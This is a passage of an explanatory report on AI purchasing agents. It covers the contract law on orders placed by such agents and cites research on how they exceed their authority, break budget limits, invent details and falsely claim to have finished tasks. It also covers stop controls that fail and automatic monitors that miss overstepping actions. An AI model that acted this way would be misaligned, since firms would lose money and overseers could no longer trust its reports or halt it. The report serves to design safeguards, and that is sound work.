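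In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". If the two sides have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, Article 7 applies it. Otherwise, it attributes the actions to the person who uses the system to take them. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the skillet case, these point to the distributor, not the company that developed the model. The distributor could not avoid attribution by showing that the result was unexpected.

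Article 8 offers some relief. It prevents the other side from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

The article covers programming errors, interference by third parties, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. It could therefore apply to an order that an agent placed because of a forged message. UNCITRAL made the article optional, partly because it was concerned that a special rule might interfere with countries' existing law on mistakes.

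### Court rulings

The leading case on mistakes in automated contracts is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. One night in April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of market prices. B2C2's program then used a price its programmer had set for such cases, ten bitcoins for one unit of another currency, ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software automatically bought ether at that price for customers whose accounts no longer held the required funds. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for about 309 ether, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

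The court held by a majority that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended, because the program did only what he had written. He had chosen the fallback price as a precaution and had not foreseen that other traders would buy by mistake. The one dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the trades would at once have seen a fundamental mistake.

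The majority's method is hard to apply to a language model because no person wrote the sentence "the order is confirmed", and the firm that wrote the agent's instructions may have been thinking of something else. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the question to judges.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it took to be Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline didn't allow claims after travel. The tribunal awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

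The tribunal in *Moffatt* based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied. It did not enforce the discount as a contract, so the case does not prove that a chatbot's promises bind its owner, though people often cite it for that. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

A Chinese ruling reported in January 2026 reached the opposite result. A chatbot gave a user false information about a college and promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The user sued the developer, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. It held that the AI could not make a legally binding declaration of its own and that the promise did not express the developer's intention. The distributor would find this argument harder to make because it deployed its agent to order goods, while the developer did not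 deploy its chatbot to offer compensation.

New statutes have mostly removed defences rather than settled when a contract exists. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system have been unable to argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule concerns harm in general, and it is unclear how much it adds in a dispute over an order.

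### Does the distributor have to pay for the skillets?

The agent's email almost certainly counts as the distributor's. Once the supplier had shipped the goods, a contract probably existed, however a court interpreted the supplier's first question. The distributor's best remaining argument is the legal doctrine of mistake.

Under the general American rule, a party that alone was mistaken can undo a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and seriously harmed that party, and if the party did not bear the risk of the mistake. It must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. The distributor could point out that it usually buys 40 skillets, and that "confirmed" is an odd word for an order nobody has placed. But the supplier itself suggested 500, so a yes would hardly have seemed suspicious,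 and a busy salesperson would probably have read "confirmed" as a slightly clumsy acceptance.

Article 8 would probably lead to the same result if it applied. The distributor might satisfy the first condition, although a firm that lets a language model answer suppliers can reasonably expect an occasional misreading. It would have trouble meeting the second, for the same reason as before. If the agent had instead confirmed 5,000 skillets in reply to a question about 500, the supplier would have had good reason to check, and a court might well release the distributor from the contract.

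A court might also decide that a firm accepts the risk of its agent's mistakes if it chooses not to have anyone review the agent's emails. There is too little case law on language models to know how much weight judges will give to that choice.

Even if the contract stands, the distributor may not have to pay the full $7,000. A buyer that wrongly refuses goods generally has to compensate the seller for its loss. If the supplier could resell the skillets for $12 each, it would lose $2 on each of the 500 skillets, or $1,000, plus costs such as shipping. But if the warehouse accepts the delivery and keeps the skillets, the distributor owes the full price.

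### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents do things that their users have not authorised, whether or not harm follows. The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks in simulated apps. For each task, they listed specific actions that the instructions did not cover. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there from the user's account. The agent could complete every task without taking unauthorised actions, but the software did not block those actions.

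Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of them. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed their task. A firm that checked only whether the task was completed would have missed all of these actions. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to malicious instructions planted in their material (17.6%). A developer that trains its models only to resist attacks may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

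Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may not explain the whole difference, since an agent careful enough to ask may also be careful in other ways. Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. This probably overstates the risk in an ordinary office, because every task was based on a case in which an agent had overstepped, or a variation on one, and included some pressure to overstep again. But the researchers may have missed some violations, because they counted only the actions on their lists. The tasks were also short and covered many kinds of work besides buying and selling, so the 19.2% figure does not estimate how often agents make unauthorised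 contracts.

### Agents that negotiate with agents

Experiments on bargaining are closer to the distributor's situation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle with one another over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The instructions forbade the buyer to exceed its budget and the seller to sell below wholesale cost. Each pair negotiated over 50 products at five budget levels, for up to 30 rounds. The table shows how often some of the models broke these limits.

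| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |

Buyers exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price. This included a budget set 20% below the seller's cost, where no deal could satisfy both sides and the buyer should have walked away. Some agents kept bargaining until the rounds ran out, even after the seller had stated its lowest price.

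Buyers with larger budgets bargained less, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Some buyers revealed a budget above the retail price and then agreed to pay more than the listed price. A firm might therefore do better to enforce its spending limit in the harness and give the model a lower target price.

These models are old, and current ones probably break explicit limits less often. The experiment also used another model, GPT-4o, to estimate the wholesale costs and to decide when the two sides had made a deal. In a real dispute, a court would decide whether they had made one.

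*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. When several businesses sent proposals, the customers' agents chose the first one in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. An agent that does this may commit its firm before a better offer arrives, and suppliers would gain more by replying quickly than by lowering their prices.

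When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents assist people with high-stakes transactions instead of deciding for them.

### Real deals without approval

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded on the company's Slack for a week without checking any deal with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. On average, employees rated the deals as fair.

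One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The interviews with the agents' owners had lasted less than ten minutes, and the agent apparently did not know he had the first snowboard. It acted within its authority but on incomplete information. Another agent, arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up details about moving into a new home. This did no harm, but in a business negotiation a false statement can allow the other side to undo the contract or claim damages.

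In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and others Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. The employees with Haiku rated their deals just as fair. A firm may therefore not notice that its agent negotiates poorly, because each deal looks reasonable by itself.

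The employees were colleagues who had agreed in advance to honour the deals, so the experiment provides little evidence about hostile counterparties or disputes. Anthropic also says it doesn't think firms should deploy agents this way.

### The onion contract

Claudius, the vending-machine agent that journalists fooled with forged board documents, had earlier run a shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how, in the second phase of that experiment, Claudius and its supervising agent, Seymour Cash, nearly made an illegal contract. An engineer asked whether they would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions from a supplier in January. If the supplier's price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer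 would pay the shop.

This was a futures contract, and a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts for onions. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law. The contract had a starting value of only $260, so the distributor's $10,000 limit would not have stopped it. The shop could have lost more than that, since it would have owed $540 if onions had risen to $2 a pound.

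On another occasion, an employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius tried to hire him as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, it replied that its chief executive would have to approve the job anyway. The employee could hardly have claimed that Claudius had apparent authority, since he knew it was an experimental shopkeeper. A stranger who received the same offer from a company's email address might have a better case.

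An agent can also report a contract that doesn't exist. Futurism reported that, during the first phase, Claudius claimed to have visited an address from *The Simpsons* to sign a contract in person. A false record like this doesn't bind anybody, but another agent might read it and start paying.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This may also be why some agents in the bargaining experiment accepted deals they should have rejected.

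### Limits on what an agent can agree to

The most direct remedy is to let the agent negotiate and draft contracts but require a person to sign them. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could research suppliers and compare prices but had no access to a payment system, so a human had to make every purchase.

It is hard to recognise which messages need a signature. "That works for us" can commit a firm as much as a formal acceptance can, and a filter that looks for words like "accept" would miss it. It is safer to agree with each supplier that only a numbered purchase order commits the distributor. The agent can then discuss skillets by email, while the harness checks each purchase order before it goes out. The email confirming 500 skillets would have had no purchase order number, so the supplier would have known to wait.

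The check on purchase orders needs limits on quantity as well as price. At $7,000, the skillet order was below the distributor's $10,000 limit, but at 500 units it was more than 12 times the usual quantity. A rule that holds any order for more than three times the usual quantity, in this case 120 units, would have stopped it. The harness should also restrict the kinds of agreement the agent can make. It might allow orders for listed products at a fixed price, for delivery within 60 days, and send everything else to a person, including onion futures, job offers, exclusive supply deals and contracts that renew automatically.

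These limits are much weaker if they exist only as instructions to the model. The original instructions for Claudius, which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, stated that the machine held about ten products per slot and about 30 of each in stock, and told the agent not to order "excessively" more. The model had to decide what counted as excessive. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, even exact limits did not always work. A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected every purchase above the budget.

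A firm can also tell its suppliers what its agent may agree to. The owner might write that the purchasing agent is software, that it can order up to 120 units of a listed product, and that only she can approve anything larger. A supplier that has read this can't reasonably believe that an order for 500 is authorised. The notice would also help the distributor argue, under both American law and article 8, that the supplier should have recognised a mistake.

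The notice has to come from a person and state that the agent can't change it. Otherwise the agent might tell a supplier that the limit no longer applies, and the supplier could treat that email as the distributor's own. The distributor also has to follow the notice itself. If it accepts and pays for ten orders above the limit, a court may conclude that the distributor no longer meant to enforce the limit.

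Putting the limits in a signed contract would be stronger still. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, have drafted standard terms for businesses that use automated systems to make contracts. They are preparing the terms for the European Law Institute, which had not approved the draft in May 2026.

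### What the limits cost

Each of these limits makes the agent less useful. If the owner must sign every order, the firm pays a lot for an agent that does little more than write emails. The delay can also lose deals, since a supplier with a surplus may offer a low price for one afternoon and sell to someone else before the owner approves the draft. A list of permitted agreements rules out deals that nobody planned, which account for much of a good negotiator's value.

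As with confirmations by phone, approval adds little work if only unusual orders reach a person. The agent can still negotiate these orders, since the person only has to approve the result. The firm will sometimes lose a bargain to a faster buyer, but will also avoid some bad deals that looked like bargains.

Project Vend partly supports this reply. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. The shop also made fewer losses, though this can't be attributed to the procedures alone because it had also received better models and tools.

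Having a second agent give approvals would save more time but offer less protection. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and was equally enthusiastic about the onion deal.

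## Noticing, stopping and undoing a cascade

How much a cascade costs depends on how long it takes for someone to notice it, for the agent to stop, and for the firm to repair the damage. In the stock-sheet case, the distributor's agent starts ordering thermometers at 17:00 on Friday and has 128 unwanted boxes on order by Monday morning. Each further half hour adds $400. After the agent stops, the final loss depends on how much the firm can cancel or return, and both get harder as suppliers ship goods and banks settle payments.

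### Why people notice late

Most agents work through a task from start to finish, and their users look only at the final result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). A recurring task has no final result, so users have no obvious moment to check the task.

People who do check an agent's work tend to agree with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) links it to anchoring, where people agree more readily with a decision if they see it before forming their own. A manager who opens an order that the agent has already justified is at risk of both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that agents can act faster than people can review, and that supervisors may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the work.

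*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch an agent's mistakes without a warning. In the study, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

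A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the checks had failed, and in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a firm shouldn't rely on a past failure to keep its staff alert.

Asking people to approve each action doesn't solve the problem, because approval becomes a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to act. The same users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are capable of saying no. To test the effect of this habit, the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the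 request came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about the damage than a firm's staff would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to be reassuring.

As users gain experience, they seem to shift from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with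 5% for new users.

That works for a programmer sitting at the screen, but nobody at the distributor is watching on a Saturday. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents running on its models and used Claude to estimate, from limited context, how many had a person involved in some way. The share was 73% overall, 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

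### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

A firm that can't watch every step might ask its agent for a summary at the end of the day. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how reliable such summaries are. They asked agents running on 12 recent models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw just one distinctive line of it. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

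A more capable agent isn't necessarily more candid about its failures. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. When the stronger one said it had finished, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker one. But the stronger agent never admitted failure, while the weaker one did so 142 times.

Sometimes the agent itself is misinformed. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a fake confirmation that the researchers had planted. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

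Having a second model read the record of an agent's work is of only limited help. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave AI judges the transcripts of simulated customer-service tasks and asked whether the agent had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 at picking out false claims of success. Confident closing sentences misled the judges, and an agent writes such sentences when it mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one.

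Independent checks look more promising. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani cautions that the telecom tasks may also differ in other ways.

For the distributor, an independent check means comparing the agent's work with records the agent does not write, such as the bank statement, the warehouse's delivery log and the till. This matters even if the agent is honest. In the stock-sheet case, the agent would truthfully report each time that it ordered a box because the sheet showed 80 thermometers. Somebody would find the problem only by adding up the orders and comparing them with sales.

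A short program could do that every morning at 06:00. On Saturday it would find $10,400 on order for 26 boxes of a product that sells perhaps one box a month. Knight Capital's systems also sent warnings, but nobody read them, so the program's alert has to reach a person who can act on a Saturday or trigger a halt by itself.

### Why typing "stop" may not be enough

Suppose the alert reaches the purchasing manager, who types "stop ordering thermometers" into the agent's chat. If the agent runs on OpenClaw, the message may not stop anything straight away. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists 20 English phrases that abort the current run when sent alone, including "stop", "please stop" and "stop the agent". The manager's message is not on the list, so by default OpenClaw adds it to the context only after the agent has finished the actions it has already requested.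 The model then decides what to do about it. Under two other settings, the message waits until the run has ended.

Even a recognised stop command does not stop everything. To stop programs that the agent started in the background, the instructions tell the user to have the agent run a separate command. Ending a run also leaves its scheduled task active, so the distributor's agent will open the stock sheet again half an hour later unless somebody switches off the task too.

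Buttons marked "pause" or "reject" can also fail. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls of six widely used agent frameworks, and none reliably prevented every action it was supposed to. The most common fault arises when a model requests two actions at once. Say the distributor's agent asks to pay an invoice, which needs approval, and to email the supplier that payment is on its way. The framework pauses the payment but sends the email, so if the owner then rejects the payment, the supplier has already been told to expect it. All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action had this fault. Some frameworks also carried out actions after a user had cancelled the run or after its time limit had expired.

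In tests designed to expose the fault, with real models driving the frameworks, an action got through in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault didn't show up. Khan also built a separate gate that every action has to pass before it takes effect. It blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond to each action, but it can't block an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

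*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) similarly concludes that models vary in how well they comply with stop signals sent mid-task, and that compliance is reliable only when something enforces it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a stop must therefore rely on controls that the agent cannot alter or bypass. It also warns that an agent may obey a stop command from someone with no authority to give it. For instance, a dishonest supplier might tell the distributor's agent to stop chasing a late delivery.

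### Limits outside the model

The most dependable controls are those the agent can't access. A bank can cap the account's daily transfers, a prepaid card can hold only this week's budget, and the harness can refuse more than a set number of orders per hour. These limits work even when the model makes a mistake or an attacker has taken control of it.

Spending limits and rate limits catch different errors. A spending limit of $2,000 a day would not have stopped the distributor's agent from sending suppliers 500 mistaken emails, because emails cost nothing. A rate limit of 20 emails an hour would have slowed it down. A single order for $9,000 of the wrong ovens would pass any rate limit but exceed the spending limit.

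A firm can stop an agent completely by revoking its credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to log in to other systems. Without them, the agent can still try to place orders, but the supplier's system will refuse them. The firm should first revoke access to the bank, where mistakes are hardest to reverse, then to ordering and outgoing mail. It can leave the agent's logs and inbox readable, since somebody will need them to work out what happened.

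Revoking credentials does not cancel an order the supplier has already accepted or a payment the bank has already scheduled. Some systems also let a session continue for a while after the password has changed. Revoking credentials also stops the agent's useful work, so a firm with no one ready to pay the week's invoices by hand will hesitate to do it.

### One halt rule and its false alarms

An automatic halt can stop a cascade before anyone notices it. A common kind triggers after a set number of failures. Anthropic's coding agent stops and turns to the user after an automatic check has blocked three of its actions in a row or 20 in one session. A similar rule would have contained the ledger-repair loop that cost a financial firm $50,000, because the repairs kept failing. It would not stop the thermometer orders, because every order succeeds.

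The distributor needs a rule that counts successful orders. Suppose the harness holds the third and any later order for the same kind of product within seven days, and messages the manager. On Friday evening the agent orders two boxes, and by 18:30 the harness has held the third. Even if the manager doesn't read the message until Monday, the firm has spent $800 instead of $51,200. The rule has to count all thermometers, not just one product code, because an agent whose order is blocked may buy another brand. The harness should send only one message per product, since the agent will try again every half hour and nobody will read 126 alerts.

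The rule will sometimes hold orders that the firm wants. Suppose this happens twice a week and each case takes ten minutes of the manager's time, worth $5, for a total of $520 a year. If one in 20 of these holds leaves a shelf empty and costs $200 in lost profit, that adds $1,040 a year. If the weekend of thermometers would eventually have cost the firm $5,000, after cancellations and returns, the rule pays for itself if it prevents one such weekend about every three years.

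A stricter rule that held the second order in a week would have saved one more box, but it might not be worth the money. If it raised false alarms from two a week to ten, it would cost $7,800 a year, more than what was lost over the weekend it was meant to prevent.

Counting can't show whether the user wanted an unusual action. Anthropic's coding agent checks this with a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's requested actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a quick first filter missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted and flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second check of whatever the first filter flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At the distributor's 240 steps a day, false alarms would cause about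 20 interruptions a day with the first filter alone and about one with both.

A false alarm stops only one action, and the coding agent usually finds another way to proceed, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms than if each one ended the session. The 17% is a rough figure because the set of real overstepping actions contained only 52 examples.

In the test with 1,053 sessions, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Business customers who adopted the check completed about 25% more code changes, so it seems to have increased productivity. In the last two comparisons, people chose their own settings, which may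 account for part of the difference.

Willison accepts that the automatic check is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The check does much worse when the user's wishes are unclear. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich with 128 deliberately varied requests, such as cleaning up old files or canceling a job. The check missed 81% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Much of a purchasing agent's mail resembles these requests more than an obviously dangerous command.

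### What a restore leaves behind

After stopping the agent, the firm can restore a checkpoint from before the trouble began. This brings back the agent's old notes and settings but does not affect anything that has already left the firm.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for fully restoring something. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or its user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the third condition because the supplier has read it. A settled payment fails the second because somebody else controls the account holding the money. An accepted offer fails both because the supplier knows about it and may have acquired a legal right to the sale. As with the repeated payments, the restored agent also has no record of what it promised.

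A restore can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by a colleague, and then restored the saved copy. The restore erased the colleague's edit every time. A method that removed only the agent's changes kept the colleague's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out. At the distributor, restoring Friday's supplier records on Monday afternoon could erase a phone number that an employee had corrected that morning.

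### Compensation

If a firm can't undo an action, it may be able to compensate for it with a new one, such as a refund, a cancellation or a correcting email. *Cordon* (2026) similarly says that software can roll back local changes but has to delay, check or compensate for anything outsiders can see. Delaying is the easiest of these. If the harness held every order for an hour before sending it, the firm could cancel it within that hour at no cost.

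*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically undoes an agent's actions. It logs each action and pairs it with one that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If a later step fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the software reverses the logged actions, starting with the most recent. This order matters because later actions may depend on earlier ones.

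In simulated airline tasks, an ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of cases and the same agent with this software in 97%. Handing the task to a person without leaving a mess also counted as success. With the software, the model processed about 60% more text. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, then cancel the first two bookings when the third failed, as it always did. The ordinary agent never managed this in three attempts, while the agent with the software managed it twice. With a newer model, GPT-5.4, the agent with the software failed all three times, which Perera and colleagues attributed to the model making things up.

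The method has two weaknesses that matter for a purchasing agent. It starts only when something fails, so an unwanted order that goes through smoothly does not trigger it. And if the software finds no reversing action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effects, which is wrong for email.

So a person would probably have to do most of the repair at the distributor. The first call on Monday morning should go to the supplier, because boxes that haven't shipped may still be free to cancel. If 60 of the 128 boxes have shipped and the supplier charges 15% to take them back, the returns would cost $3,600, and freight and staff time might bring the total to about $5,000. Before turning the agent on again, the manager has to switch off the scheduled task and correct any note that mentions the old sheet, or the orders will resume.

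Everything that needs repair is easier to find if the agent has recorded which stored information justified each outside action, as *Always-On Agents* recommends. If the note "$18 per case" turns out to be wrong, the firm can look up every order and email that relied on it without rereading a month of correspondence.

### Which actions need approval

If people approve carelessly after the fiftieth request, it makes sense to save their attention for actions the firm can't reverse. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of action, each with its own approval rule. The table gives examples of these classes for the distributor.

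| Class | Example | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Look up a stock level | None |
| Restorable | Edit a draft order that nobody outside has seen | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Place an order that the supplier will cancel for a known fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Pay an honest supplier, who would have to agree to return the money | Ask each time |
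| Irreversible | Send a supplier confidential information | Never without a person's decision |

The budget for compensable actions reduces the number of decisions a person has to make. Suppose the distributor places 40 orders a day and the owner approves a weekly budget for routine, cancellable ones. If the budget covers 38 of each day's orders, the manager has only two to decide on and is more likely to read both.

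Sources classify the actions differently. Waghmare and Sufi class any message intended for an outsider as irreversible, while *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. The first rule would stop a purchasing agent from even thanking a supplier without permission, and the second would let it confirm an order for 500 skillets and apologise afterwards. Neither rule is sensible for every email. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, asking permission each time would be quite practical, but an office agent would probably have to ask more often because it writes to outsiders much more than a coding agent does.

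The ranking also doesn't measure how much harm an action does. A thank-you email is harmless even though it can't be undone, and 128 boxes of thermometers are a problem even though each one is easy to cancel. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and intend their classes to supplement other limits. The distributor would do best to use both, letting its agent send routine replies freely, requiring approval for any message that commits the firm, and applying the weekly count to all orders, however easy they are to cancel.

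Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about one and a half times per run. A much simpler rule, which requires approval for any action that changes something, would have required it 1,895 times. The ranking therefore did not reduce interruptions in this test, which did not include a budget approved in advance. It caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace, while the simpler rule caught it in 18, but the whole difference came from treating website visits as a possible way to leak data.

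The approver also needs to see the right information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers a mix of requests from an imaginary agent, half of which were unsafe. Some saw only a short description of the next action, while others saw the user's original instruction, the relevant earlier steps, and a sentence on what the action would cause.

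| | Short description | Consequences shown |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply providing the information. A plain list of the same facts in time order brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%, and with only 20 people per version, the further drop to 24.2% could be chance. For the held thermometer order, a request that reads "Order one box, $400?" is easy to approve without checking the stock sheet, but most managers would look at the sheet if the request read "Third box since 17:00 today; the stock sheet has not changed since the first".

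Hossain and colleagues also let the software behind these messages block actions without anyone's approval. For one agent, the number of runs with an unsafe outcome fell from 52 of 120 to six, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 of 120 to 100. A second agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. When the software could check only part of what the agent had done, the first agent completed just 77% of its legitimate tasks, because the software blocked whatever it couldn't check. A firm that wants automatic blocking without much lost work therefore has to connect the software to all the systems its agent uses.
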